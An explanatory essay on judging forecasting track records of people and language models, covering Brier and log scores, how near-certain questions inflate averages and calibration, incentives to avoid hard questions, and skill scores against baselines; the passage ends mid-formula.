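# Easy questions and the track records of human and machine forecasters

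## What is a forecasting track record, and when is a question easy?

A forecasting track record lists the probabilities that a person or machine gave for future events, along with what happened. Governments, companies and charities use such records to decide whose forecasts to act on. The usual summary is an average score over many questions. That average depends on the questions as well as the forecaster's skill, and a batch of questions with almost certain answers can make it look very good.

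Most track records are based on yes/no questions. The question writer must specify the event, the deadline and the source that will settle the answer. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had language models write 1,499 such questions, including one on whether the US would reach 2,000 reported measles cases in 2025. A forecaster answers with a probability, such as 70%. After the deadline, somebody checks the source and resolves the question as yes or no. Careful human checking took an average of 13 minutes per question, even with AI help. Sometimes the answer can't be determined. For example, a US government shutdown stopped the data collection behind one of the questions. The organisers then annul the question and nobody gets a score for it. Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 4% of their questions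 need annulling, compared with a historical rate of about 8% on Metaculus, a large forecasting website.

We can learn very little about forecasters from a single resolved question. If the event happens, the person who said 60% and the person who said 70% both look sensible, and only a long run of outcomes can show who had the better probabilities. Track records are therefore averages over many questions, which requires a rule that gives each forecast a numerical score.

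### Turning forecasts into a score

The most common scoring rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, averaged over questions. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced a leading test of AI forecasters, gives the score for one question as (f − o)², where f is the probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the answer is yes and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it is no. Lower scores are better. A perfect record scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

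Some older studies use an earlier version, which adds the squared error on "yes" to the squared error on "no" and so runs from 0 to 2. In *Compromising improves forecasting*, for instance, a 70% forecast of rain earns 0.18 when it rains, and a 50% forecast always earns 0.5. For yes/no questions, halving these numbers makes them comparable with modern ones. The conversion matters for the famous tournaments of the 2010s. The best individual in the second year of the Good Judgment Project, a research team with thousands of volunteer forecasters, scored 0.14 according to Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, which is roughly 0.07 on the modern scale. (Only roughly, because some of the questions had more than two possible answers.)

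The main alternative is the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It is 0 for a perfect forecast and negative otherwise, so higher is better. The table gives both scores for four forecasts of "yes".

| Forecast | Brier, if yes | Brier, if no | Log, if yes | Log, if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | −0.36 | −1.20 |
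| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.980 | −0.01 | −4.6 |
| 99.9% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | −0.001 | −6.9 |

The two rules differ most for forecasts near 0% or 100%. A forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% and turns out wrong loses another 2.3 points on the log score but hardly anything on the Brier score. Someone who gave 0% to an event that happened has a log score of minus infinity, and their average stays there however well they forecast later. Metaculus avoids this by limiting yes/no forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%, according to its *Scores FAQ*.

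Both rules are proper scoring rules, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Many natural-looking rules lack this property, such as one that awards points equal to the probability a forecaster gave to the correct answer. Metaculus works through this example for the chance of rolling a six with a fair die. A forecaster who honestly says 17% expects 0.72 points, while one who says 5% expects 0.80, so forecasters gain by exaggerating. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, the honest answer has an expected score of 0.139 and the exaggerated one 0.153.

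Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster calls 20% likely, about 20% happen. Calibration is worth having, but it is easy to achieve. About 29% of the questions from Bosse and colleagues resolved yes, so someone who answered 29% to every question would have been almost perfectly calibrated without indicating which events to expect. A useful forecaster also gives higher probabilities to the things that happen than to the things that don't. In the same study, OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini was slightly better calibrated than the larger GPT-5, but it was worse at distinguishing questions that resolved yes from those that resolved no, and it had the worse Brier score, 0.155 against 0.149.

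### Who keeps records

The best-known human records belong to superforecasters, who earned that name through top results in geopolitical forecasting tournaments sponsored from 2011 to 2015 by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. The Good Judgment Project won the tournaments. At the end of each year, it put its top 2% of forecasters in teams together, as Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) describe in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*. Kokotajlo reports that roughly 70% of superforecasters kept their rank from one year to the next, far more than luck would produce.

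Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus let anyone build a track record. Metaculus scores a forecast for as long as it stands, so a person who leaves an old number in place for a month is scored on it for the whole month. On prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. The price serves as the crowd's probability, and a trader's profit is a rough track record. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting a company founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months.

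That AI was a language-model forecaster, meaning a large language model that gives probabilities for future events, either alone or inside a system with search and other tools. The surrounding program typically takes the model through a long research process before it answers. Such systems now compete in the same contests as people. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that they held five of the top ten places in Metaculus's summer cup on 20 August 2026. Metaculus also runs a contest between its professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals finished the summer 2026 season ahead, by a margin that chance could easily have produced.

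### Three meanings of "easy"

In *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, an essay by a Metaculus employee, King Odysseus hears that the oracle of Delphi has an excellent Brier score and replies that maybe it only answered the easy questions. The objection is fair, but "easy" can mean at least three things, and each affects a track record differently.

An easy question is often one whose outcome is nearly certain. ForecastBench, the test that Karger and colleagues built, takes some of its questions from forecasting platforms and prediction markets and generates others from data series. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger list several questions from the round of 28 September 2025, including whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030. No crew had ever travelled further than the Moon. An informed person would probably have put the chance below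 5%, and anyone who gave a low probability was going to score well.

There is no agreed threshold for near-certainty. The essay about Odysseus counts a question as easy if its true probability is above five sixths or below one sixth. The tournament organisers of the 2010s tried to choose questions with a reasonable answer between 10% and 90%. Bosse and colleagues considered discarding questions that a simple forecaster put below 2% or above 98%, but kept them because there were so few. A workable compromise is to call a question near-certain if an informed person would put its probability above about 95% or below about 5% when the forecast is made.

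The last few words of that definition matter because the answers to questions tend to become more certain as their deadlines approach. Another question in the same ForecastBench round was whether hostilities between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties between 2 June and 30 September 2025. In early June, forecasters had to make a judgment about two nuclear-armed neighbours. By 28 September, two days before the deadline, they mostly needed the casualty count so far.

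"Easy" can also mean that a novice would be unsure but could look the answer up. The same round included a question on whether the Canadian swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold the world record in the 400-metre individual medley a month later. A person who doesn't follow swimming might say 60%. A few minutes of reading would show that McIntosh already held the record (ForecastBench supplies this fact along with the question) and that the record in any one event rarely falls in a given month. The novice would then be almost certain of the answer, because the doubt came mostly from not knowing about swimming.

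However, looking things up often yields only a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened in the past, rather than a near-certain answer. ForecastBench also asked whether the Philippines would see more riots in a 30-day period than its average over the previous year. Past counts are public, so a forecaster can check whether a few months with many riots pulled the average up. If so, most months will fall below the average, and the forecaster might improve their estimate by lowering it from 50% to 40%, though the outcome would still be very uncertain.

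Bosse and colleagues distinguish research difficulty, which is how hard it is to get better information, from judgment difficulty, which is how hard it is to predict well once everyone has the same information. Questions that depend on a look-up are low in judgment difficulty, but their research difficulty depends on who is looking. Language models can search a lot of data quickly, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, acknowledges that this may give them an advantage over people on the questions that come from data series. Models still get some look-ups wrong. One of the 1,499 questions was whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list. The models that resolved it needed to query a database, but they relied on ordinary search results and got the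 answer wrong.

The remaining sense of "easy" is that everyone happens to score well, which is how teachers use the word about exams. *Controlling item difficulty for automatic vocabulary question generation* explains that in classical test theory, an item that eight out of ten people answer correctly has a difficulty index of 0.8, and a higher index means an easier item. This works reasonably well for vocabulary, where the right answer exists before the test begins, but it can mislead when applied to forecasts. Suppose ten competent people all give an event an 80% chance and it happens. Each gets a Brier score of 0.04, and the question looks easy in hindsight, but there was a one in five chance that all ten would get 0.64 and the question would look hard. So for judging a record, difficulty has to mean how badly we should expect competent forecasters to score, given what they can know when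 they answer. Nobody can observe that directly, so people have to estimate it from imperfect evidence, such as the scores others happened to get.

A forecaster's score depends on the difficulty of the question as well as on skill. The best forecast for a fair coin toss is 50%, which gets a Brier score of 0.25. That is a poor score by the standards of any leaderboard, but no forecaster can expect to do better. The best forecast for rolling a six with a fair die has an expected score of 0.139, which looks much better but shows no more skill. *A complaint about using average Brier scores*, a short forum post, therefore warns against comparing the averages of people who answered different questions. Bosse and colleagues put share-price questions in the same class as dice because nobody should expect to beat an efficient market consistently.

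Tetlock and Gardner (2015), in *Ten Commandments for Aspiring Superforecasters*, advise forecasters to spend their effort on questions that are neither too easy nor too hard. They call questions "clocklike" if a rule of thumb gets close to the answer and "cloud-like" if even elaborate models do no better than guessing. Their 2015 example of a hopeless question was who would win the 2028 US presidential election. The advice is good for forecasters deciding how to use their time, but someone reading a forecaster's record has to work out how many of the questions fell between these extremes, and the average score alone doesn't show that.

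By November 2026 the averages of the best AI systems were good enough to make this a practical problem. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, and that people need to learn how this success decays on other kinds of questions. Some of the questions that governments and AI companies most want answered are about rare, high-stakes events, such as whether an AI system will cause a disaster with many deaths in the coming year. Such a question resembles the one about Mars, since most forecasters would give a small probability and most years would prove them right. But there is no long history of AI disasters from which to take a base rate, and the difference between 3% and 0.03% matters a great deal to anyone deciding on precautions. Alexander counts among recent misses the 5% chance that leading human and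 AI forecasters gave in summer 2026 to AI solving one of mathematics' Millennium Problems that year. Is a good average on Mars landings and swimming records any evidence of how far to trust the same forecaster on rare, high-stakes questions about AI?

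## How do near-certain questions improve a score?

Near-certain questions improve an average Brier score because the best score anyone can expect depends on how uncertain the event is. Suppose that an event has a true probability p, meaning the best estimate that the available information allows, and that a forecaster says f. The event happens with probability p, and the forecaster then scores (f − 1)². Otherwise the score is f². The expected score is therefore

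p(f − 1)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The term (f − p)² is the forecaster's error and is zero when f equals p. The term p(1 − p) remains however good the forecaster is. It equals 0.25 for an event with a 50% chance, 0.16 at 20% or 80%, 0.0475 at 5% and 0.0196 at 2%. The blog post *Can you cheat the Brier score?* works through this algebra and compares predicting whether a plane will crash with predicting whether it will arrive late.

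The p(1 − p) term can outweigh large errors. A forecaster who gives a 39% chance to events with a 2% chance is badly wrong, but still expects a score of 0.157, slightly better than the 0.16 a perfect forecaster expects on events with a 20% chance. The log score has the same weakness, since a perfect forecaster expects −0.69 on a coin toss and −0.10 on a 2% event.

### A worked example

Suppose two forecasters answer 100 hard questions. Half of the events have a true probability of 20% and the other half 80%. The skilled forecaster knows which are which, gives the right probability each time and has an expected average score of 0.16. The unskilled forecaster can't tell them apart, says 50% every time and scores 0.25. Suppose they then answer 400 more questions about events with a 2% chance, and both correctly say 2%.

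| Questions | Skilled | Unskilled | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hard questions | 0.160 | 0.250 | 0.090 |
| 400 near-certain questions | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0 |
| All 500 | 0.048 | 0.066 | 0.018 |

The unskilled forecaster's average on the full set is 0.066, which looks far better than the skilled forecaster's 0.16 on the hard questions alone. Someone choosing between them on those two numbers would pick the unskilled forecaster. About 64 easy questions would be enough to lower the unskilled forecaster's average to 0.16.

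The gap between the two also shrinks, from 0.09 to 0.018, when both answer all 500 questions. The forecaster with the worse score, 0.066, still knows nothing about the only questions on which advice would have been useful. But because always saying 50% earns 0.25, someone who sees scores of 0.048 and 0.066 might conclude that both forecasters are excellent and roughly equal.

A real score of this kind prompted the blog post. In a podcast interview, Anthony Aguirre, a founder of Metaculus, reported that the site had a Brier score of 0.072 on about 80 recent questions. The interviewer said the number seemed low but she had no frame of reference for it. Her hesitation was justified, because a perfect forecaster would average 0.072 on events that each had about an 8% chance, but the same score could be poor on easier questions. A skill score, which compares a forecaster with a simple baseline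 on the same questions, would have been more informative.

Near-certain questions also leave little room to show skill. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a test with 50 coin-toss questions and 50 questions about events with a 5% chance. One forecaster predicts every rare-event outcome correctly and with certainty but can only say 50% on the coin tosses, and averages 0.125. Another has no special insight into the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the coin tosses, and averages about 0.10, which is the better score. Forecasting 5% on every rare-event question already gives an expected score of 0.0475, so perfect foresight can improve the score on those questions by only that much.

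### When both forecasters answer the same questions

Adding near-certain questions doesn't change which of two forecasters ranks first if both answer the same questions and do equally well on the easy ones. It also barely affects a paired significance test, which divides the average per-question difference between their scores by the standard error of that average. Researchers usually want the result to be above about 2 before they rule out luck.

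On a hard question in the example, the skilled forecaster scores 0.04 with probability 80% and 0.64 with probability 20%, while the unskilled forecaster always scores 0.25. The skilled forecaster is ahead by 0.21 four times in five and behind by 0.39 otherwise. These differences have a mean of 0.09 and a standard deviation of 0.24. With 100 hard questions, the standard error is 0.24/√100 = 0.024, and the test statistic is 0.09/0.024 = 3.75.

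The 400 easy questions add 400 differences of exactly zero. The mean difference falls to 0.018, but the standard deviation also falls, to 0.113, and there are now 500 questions. The standard error is 0.113/√500 = 0.0051, so the test statistic is 3.56, hardly lower than before.

This holds for any amount of padding. Let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of the differences on n hard questions, and let h be the share of all questions that are hard. The test statistic is then

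μ√n / √(σ² + (1 − h)μ²)

Without padding, h is 1 and this reduces to the usual μ√n/σ. With unlimited padding, h approaches zero and the denominator rises only from 0.24 to 0.256 in the example, which leaves a test statistic of 3.51. Small disagreements on the easy questions would make little difference. If the unskilled forecaster said 5% when the true probability was 2%, the expected penalty would be 0.03² = 0.0009 per easy question.

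The test statistic drops to about 1.8 if an analyst calculates a separate margin of error for each forecaster's average instead of using a paired test. A real difference in skill then no longer looks statistically significant. About eight of the 400 unlikely events will happen, and both forecasters will receive a penalty of 0.96 for each. A paired test cancels these shared penalties, but separate margins of error count them as noise in both averages. If the two forecasters had answered different sets of questions of the same kind, they would not have shared these penalties, and no analysis of the raw scores could remove the noise.

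Padding a set with easy questions therefore misleads people when they compare averages from different question sets, or when they take a small gap on a shared set to mean that two forecasters are almost equally skilled.

### Calibration charts

A calibration chart groups forecasts into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and plots how often the events in each bin happened. When forecasts are well calibrated, the points fall close to the diagonal. Near-certain questions can also make this chart look good.

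Suppose a third, overconfident forecaster answers the 100 hard questions, saying 5% for the 50 events whose true probability is 20% and 95% for the 50 whose true probability is 80%. A chart of these questions alone would show the problem, because about 20% of the events called 5% likely would happen. But if the forecaster also answers the 400 easy questions, correctly saying 2%, the lowest bin holds 450 forecasts. The average forecast in that bin is 2.3%, and about 18 of the 450 events, or 4%, happen. That point is almost on the diagonal, so the bin's 50 bad forecasts can't be seen on the chart. Only the 90–100% bin, with its 50 forecasts, still looks wrong.

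Summary measures of calibration usually don't show even this. Bosse and colleagues sort forecasts into ten bins and average the squared gap between the mean forecast and the observed frequency in each bin, weighted by the number of forecasts in it. By that measure, the overconfident forecaster's calibration error falls from 0.0225 on the hard questions to 0.0025 on the full set. For comparison, the five combinations of models that they tested on all their questions had errors between 0.013 and 0.026.

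When most of the answers are No, a less informative forecaster can also come out ahead on calibration, as GPT-5 Mini did against GPT-5. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals, with a question about whether each will become pope. Someone who gives every cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to everyone else. That forecaster looks worse on a calibration chart, because one of the five events given a 10% chance happened, which is a rate of 20%. The better-informed forecaster does get the better Brier score, but only slightly (0.0085 versus 0.0099, where lower is better).

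Overconfidence about near-certain events can stay hidden for a long time. A person who says 0% when the true probability is 1% has an even chance of answering 69 such questions without a miss. Until the first miss, this person's Brier score will be slightly better than that of someone who says 1%.

### How easy questions enter a record

The person who writes the questions has the most direct control over their difficulty. The blog post describes a hypothetical rival site, "Metaculus Prime", trying to beat Metaculus's score. Metaculus was asking whether SpaceX would land people on Mars before 2030, so the rival asks whether it will do so before 2020. Forecasters of equal skill would score better on the rival's version. Question writers can also control difficulty through numerical thresholds. A question about whether the world will have more than X electric cars by some date is trivial if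 X is very high or very low, while a value in the middle can make 0.25 the best expected score. According to the post, there was no sign that Metaculus was manipulating its questions in this way.

Easy questions also get into question sets by accident. Bosse and colleagues told their question-writing system to reject trivial questions and kept only those that an AI checker rated "great". They then asked expert forecasters to review 149 of these questions, and the experts judged 25 of them, about one in six, trivial or otherwise uninteresting.

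Questions that were uncertain when people first asked them can become near-certain when a model is tested on them after they resolve. Researchers often give a language model resolved questions and ask it to forecast as if from an earlier date, which saves months of waiting. But the fact that a question has resolved can give away its answer. Paleka and colleagues use the example of a question from 2021 on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, which she would have done in 2026. A model that knows it is being tested in 2025 on resolved questions can work out that the answer must be No. In a data set that Halawi and colleagues published in 2024, Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions had resolved early in a way that gave away the answer, including one on whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. In a 2025 data set by Tao and colleagues, the share was at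 least 10%. ForecastBench largely avoids this problem because it asks about future events.

### Forecasters who choose their questions

On many platforms, forecasters can choose which questions to answer. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) proves that this gives forecasters with a good (low) average score a reason to avoid uncertain questions. A forecaster whose average is p(1 − p) should expect to worsen it by answering any question with a true probability between p and 1 − p, even if they know that probability exactly.

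The skilled forecaster in the worked example averages 0.048 on the full set, which corresponds to a p of about 5%. To protect that average, this person should skip every question they would put between 5% and 95% and answer only the near-certain ones. An honest forecast between 22% and 78% would make the average worse whatever happened, since even the more favorable outcome would score above 0.048.

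There is less evidence on how many people respond to this incentive. *A complaint about using average Brier scores* gives a first-person account of feeling put off highly uncertain questions after adding a forecasting tool to a group's chat. This is one person's experience, but it shows that the score can discourage people from answering such questions even when they have no plan to cheat.

Some platforms instead subtract the crowd's Brier score from the forecaster's, which makes near-certain questions unattractive. Sempere and Lawsen consider a question where the crowd says 5% and one forecaster knows that the answer is No. They calculate that saying 0% would give that forecaster an advantage of only 0.00125, whereas good forecasters have average advantages of around 0.05 or more. A forecaster who wants the best average would skip the question. Adding up the advantages instead of averaging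 them removes this incentive, but people can then climb the rankings by answering as many questions as possible.

### Deadlines and defaults

Many questions ask whether something will happen by a certain date, and the answer is usually No. About 70% of Metaculus's yes/no questions have resolved No, and the share is similar for the questions from Bosse and colleagues. That alone doesn't make the questions near-certain. If 30% of events happened, a forecaster who said 30% every time would score 0.21, only a little better than one who always said 50%.

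However, some kinds of deadline question are much easier than average. Bosse and colleagues noticed that when a large institution had announced plans to do something, questions about whether it would do so within three months almost always resolved No. EU policy deadlines were a common example. A forecaster who has learned that governments are slow knows something useful, but on a test with fifty such questions, they get credit for that one piece of knowledge fifty times.

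Defaults can also change. In a forum comment, Dubrawski quotes Aguirre's rough count that 54% of Metaculus's yes/no questions resolved Yes over about four months of the Covid-19 pandemic. Someone who forecast 30% on every question then would have scored about 0.31, worse than someone who always said 50%.

### Averaging over time

Even a hard question can become nearly certain before it closes. Some platforms calculate a Brier score for each day that a forecast stands and then average the daily scores. Suppose a question stays open for 100 days, and nobody can do better than a forecast of 50% for the first 20. Then news nearly settles the question, and a forecaster says 1% for the remaining 80 days. If the event doesn't happen, the average score is 0.05, compared with 0.25 for the first 20 days alone.

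The choice of days can change a score greatly. Metaculus illustrates its tournament rules with a question about whether the Tokyo Olympics would be held in 2021. One forecaster said 10% for two days and 55% for the next two. The Games went ahead, so the average of the four daily Brier scores would be 0.51, while the final forecast alone would score 0.20. According to *exploring metaculus community predictions*, an analysis of the site's record, the average over all times contains more information. At the time, Metaculus by default judged the forecast that stood when the question resolved.

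Averaging over time rewards people who notice important news early, but a plain average doesn't separate this from accuracy in the last few days. *Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts in Prediction Tournaments* argues that earlier forecasts deserve more credit than equally accurate later ones. For example, predicting an industry's annual sales to within 1% a year before publication is a greater achievement than doing so five days before.

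Daily averaging can also reward dishonest forecasts when a question closes as soon as the event happens. Sempere and Lawsen found this flaw in the rule that Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, used in 2021. In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening in two weeks, and otherwise the question stays open for a year and resolves No. The early forecast makes up the whole score if the event happens, but it counts for only two of the 52 weeks if the event doesn't happen, and the forecaster can say 0% for the rest.

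The best early forecast under this rule is 74%, although the true chance is 10%. Its expected score is 0.026, compared with 0.081 for the honest forecast. Sempere and Lawsen point to a question about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office, on which the crowd's early forecasts looked too high, as would be expected under this incentive. They don't think the forecasters did this deliberately. But they quote a highly ranked forecaster on another site who explained that a Yes would earn a lot of points soon, while a No was probably five years away, by which time the points wouldn't matter.

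### Reasons to keep some easy questions

The worked example assumed that both forecasters correctly gave the unlikely events a 2% chance, but real forecasters often don't. Removing every near-certain question would hide false alarms, which can be expensive if a government prepares for disasters that were never likely. If the skilled forecaster had given all the 2% events a 20% chance, their average on the full set would have risen from 0.048 to 0.074, which is worse than the unskilled forecaster's 0.066.

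Language models make errors of this size in simulations. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models about events in simulated worlds. They replayed each world 1,000 times from the same starting point to get a close estimate of each event's true probability, which let them remove the p(1 − p) term and measure the forecaster's error directly. In a city-building game, they asked each model 940 questions about events with a chance of 5% or less. The average true probability was 1.5%, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. More capable models overestimated by less. The researchers mostly used the lowest available reasoning settings, and the size of the bias depended on how they asked the questions, so these figures may overstate the errors of a full forecasting system.

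The mix of questions can reverse a ranking. In the strategy game FreeCiv, the models that did best on rare events tended to do worst on questions with probabilities between 5% and 95%, and the two rankings had a correlation of −0.70. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 ranked first of 24 on rare events but 22nd on the mid-range questions, while Google's Gemini 3 Flash ranked 18th on rare events and first on the mid-range questions. In the city-building game, however, models that did well on rare events also tended to do well on the mid-range questions, with a correlation of 0.76.

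Much of the reversal in FreeCiv came from models that gave low probabilities to almost everything. This helped on rare events, but on 50 questions about events with at least a 95% chance, every model did worse than a forecaster who always said 50%. A useful set of easy questions should therefore include both events that will almost certainly happen and events that almost certainly won't. Reports should also give separate scores for near-certain and uncertain questions, because with a single average, whoever chooses the mix of questions can influence who ranks first.

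## What does comparison with a simple baseline show?

A forecaster can be right almost every time and still do worse than someone who always gives the same answer. In the classic case, Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of a tornado forecasting experiment in 1884. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) recounts the argument that followed. Finley had forecast, usually twice a day from March to May, whether conditions in each of 18 districts favoured tornadoes. The table totals the results.

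| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6% of the time. Two months later, G. K. Gilbert pointed out in the same journal that someone who always forecast no tornado would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2% of the time. He objected that Finley had treated forecasting a tornado and forecasting no tornado as equally difficult.

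Finley's forecasts did contain information, though. A tornado followed 28% of the warnings and only 0.9% of the other forecasts. Finley gave 28 correct warnings and 72 false alarms, so the forecasts were better than never warning anyone if a missed tornado does more than about 2.6 times as much harm as a false alarm. Briggs and Ruppert show in *Assessing the Skill of Yes/No Forecasts for Markov Observations* that the best naive forecast depends on the harm done by each kind of error as well as the base rate. If a missed tornado did more than 54 times as much harm as a false alarm, the best constant forecast would have been "tornado" every time.

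### Skill scores

Gilbert proposed subtracting the hits that luck would produce. Someone who issued 100 warnings at random would expect 1.8 hits, since tornadoes occurred in 1.8% of cases. He subtracted 1.8 both from Finley's 28 hits and from the number of cases in which Finley forecast a tornado or one occurred, then divided the first result by the second. This gave 0.216, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what a random forecaster would get. Within months the philosopher C. S. Peirce and the mathematician M. H. Doolittle had published their own corrections, which gave 0.523 and 0.142. All three found some skill in the forecasts, but their figures differ so much that scores can be compared only if they come from the same formula.

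For probability forecasts, the usual formula today is

skill score = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score ÷ baseline's Brier score)

A perfect forecaster gets a score of 1, or 100%, and one who only matches the baseline gets 0. The score has no lower limit. According to EUMeTrain's *Skill Scores*, a negative score means one might as well use the baseline.

Suppose that 5% of the events in a set of questions happen. Forecasting 5% for every question gives a Brier score of 0.0475, while forecasting 50% for every question gives 0.25. A forecaster with a score of 0.045 has a skill score of 82% against the 50% baseline. Against the base rate, the skill score is 1 − 0.045/0.0475, so the forecaster has removed only about 5% of the error.

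### Always 50% and the base rate

Beating "always 50%" proves very little. Of the questions from Bosse and colleagues, 29% resolved yes, so a constant forecast of 29% would have scored about 0.206. GPT-5's score of 0.149 is 40% better than always saying 50%, but only about 28% better than always saying 29%.

Beating the base rate takes some ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones, and it can be an achievement. *DJF Period evaluation completed*, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), reports on a contest to forecast the weather three and four weeks ahead. The organisers singled out the winner and six other teams for beating "climatology", the historical record for a given place and time of year, which is hard to improve on that far ahead.

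### No change and extrapolation

Another simple baseline assumes that things will stay as they are. Meteorologists call it persistence, and *Forecast Verification*, a guide from the Australian weather research centre CAWCR, lists it with chance and climatology as the standard unskilled forecasts. For a question about whether a government will fall, this baseline gives a probability near zero. A forecaster who beats it must have anticipated some changes.

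Researchers who forecast armed conflict have found it difficult to beat a simple baseline. VIEWS, an early-warning project for political violence, ran a contest to predict changes in the number of people killed in fighting. Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2025), in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge*, report that a forecast of "no change" beat most entries on common measures of accuracy. Even sophisticated models tended to miss the outbreak of conflict in places that had been peaceful.

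VIEWS then organised a second contest, in which 13 teams gave probabilities for the possible numbers of deaths each month. The main score, the continuous ranked probability score, adds up the Brier scores for the question "will the number of deaths be x or fewer?" at every value of x, so lower is better. Each case was one country in one month, and in 87% of cases nobody died.

Hegre and colleagues tried several baselines on the years 2018 to 2023. Always predicting zero deaths had an average error of 56.84. Assuming that the last known monthly figure would continue did better in each of the first three years, but its average error over all six was 158.16. Sudden peaks in the death toll had raised its error, which was 679 in 2023 alone. Treating a country's previous 12 months as 12 equally likely outcomes did best, with an average error of 49.36. The ranking of baselines varies, so analysts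 need to test several on the questions at hand.

The choice of baseline can greatly change a skill score. The contest also covered small squares of land in Africa and the Middle East, about 55 kilometres across near the equator, and 99% of the monthly figures for these squares were zero. Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2025), in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*, describe the models that ranked first on the squares when VIEWS scored the forecasts for July 2024 to June 2025. In tests on data from 2023, their main model had an error of 0.2147. The table compares this with four baselines.

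| Baseline for 2023 | Baseline's error | Model's skill score |
|---|---|---|
| Last known figure continues | 9.7500 | 98% |
| Same square, earlier 12 months | 0.5237 | 59% |
| Same square and its neighbours, earlier 12 months | 0.2499 | 14% |
| Always zero | 0.2236 | 4% |

Mittermaier and colleagues reported all of these errors, but a less scrupulous team could have advertised the 98%.

The 4% probably understates how good the model was. Its yearly error depended almost entirely on how many people were killed, which a few very deadly battles can determine and no model predicted well. The researchers also used a version of the log score that sorts deaths into ranges. Its yearly values mostly follow how often any violence occurs. The model scored 0.0863 on this measure in 2023, compared with 0.1210 for always predicting zero and 0.014 for a perfect forecast. When a perfect score isn't zero,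 *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* defines the skill score as the share of the possible improvement over the baseline that the forecaster achieves. Here that share is about a third.

Extrapolation goes further than "no change" by assuming that recent trends will continue. The best-known comparison between extrapolation and people is in Philip Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, based on a project that ran for almost 20 years. In that project, experts divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. Guessing at random among three outcomes is like always saying 50% on a yes/no question.

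The experts made about 28,000 predictions. According to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, the average expert was only slightly more accurate than random guessing and slightly less accurate than simple algorithms that predicted more of the same. In the book review *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins adds that more sophisticated statistical models beat the experts by a much wider margin. These models estimated how each quantity depended on its own past values and those of other quantities.

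People often overstate this result as proof that experts know nothing. *Long range subjective probability*, a later paper that uses data from the same project, says that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts did. But it confirms that the experts had trouble beating base rates on whether leaders would lose office, and that specialists struggled to outperform experts from other fields. LeCompte notes in *Expert Political Judgment* that doctrinaire experts predicted too much change and that open-minded, self-critical experts consistently beat them. Predicting change too often puts experts at a disadvantage against an algorithm that predicts more of the same.

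An expert who beats extrapolation knows something that can't be learned from the past values of the series, such as why a trend is about to end. Governments usually hope to get this kind of knowledge from their advisers.

### Crowd forecasts and market prices

The price on a prediction market, or the average forecast on a platform, is usually the hardest baseline to beat because it combines what many people know. Someone who beats it over many questions has found information that others missed or has weighed the available information better. Failing to beat it is weak evidence against a forecaster, since a skilled person who agrees with an accurate market will only match it.

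Comparison with the crowd also exposes copying. A person, or a language model that can see market prices, may earn an excellent Brier score by repeating the crowd's number, but the skill score against the crowd will then be zero. The writer of the blog Entropic Thoughts did well in two quarterly tournaments and then spent a third without looking at the crowd's forecasts. The results were bad, and the writer concluded that a large part of the earlier success had come from smoothing out noise in the crowd's numbers. (The writer also updated forecasts less actively that quarter, which may explain some of the decline.)

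### When the base rate is too easy to beat

A single base rate for a whole set of questions can make a forecaster look far more skilled than they are. The reason is clearest from a formula that Allan Murphy, the historian of the Finley affair, published in 1973. Sort the forecasts into groups with the same stated probability. For group k, let wₖ be its share of all forecasts, fₖ the stated probability and oₖ the share of its events that happened, and let ō be the share of all events that happened. Then

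Brier score = Σwₖ(fₖ − oₖ)² − Σwₖ(oₖ − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

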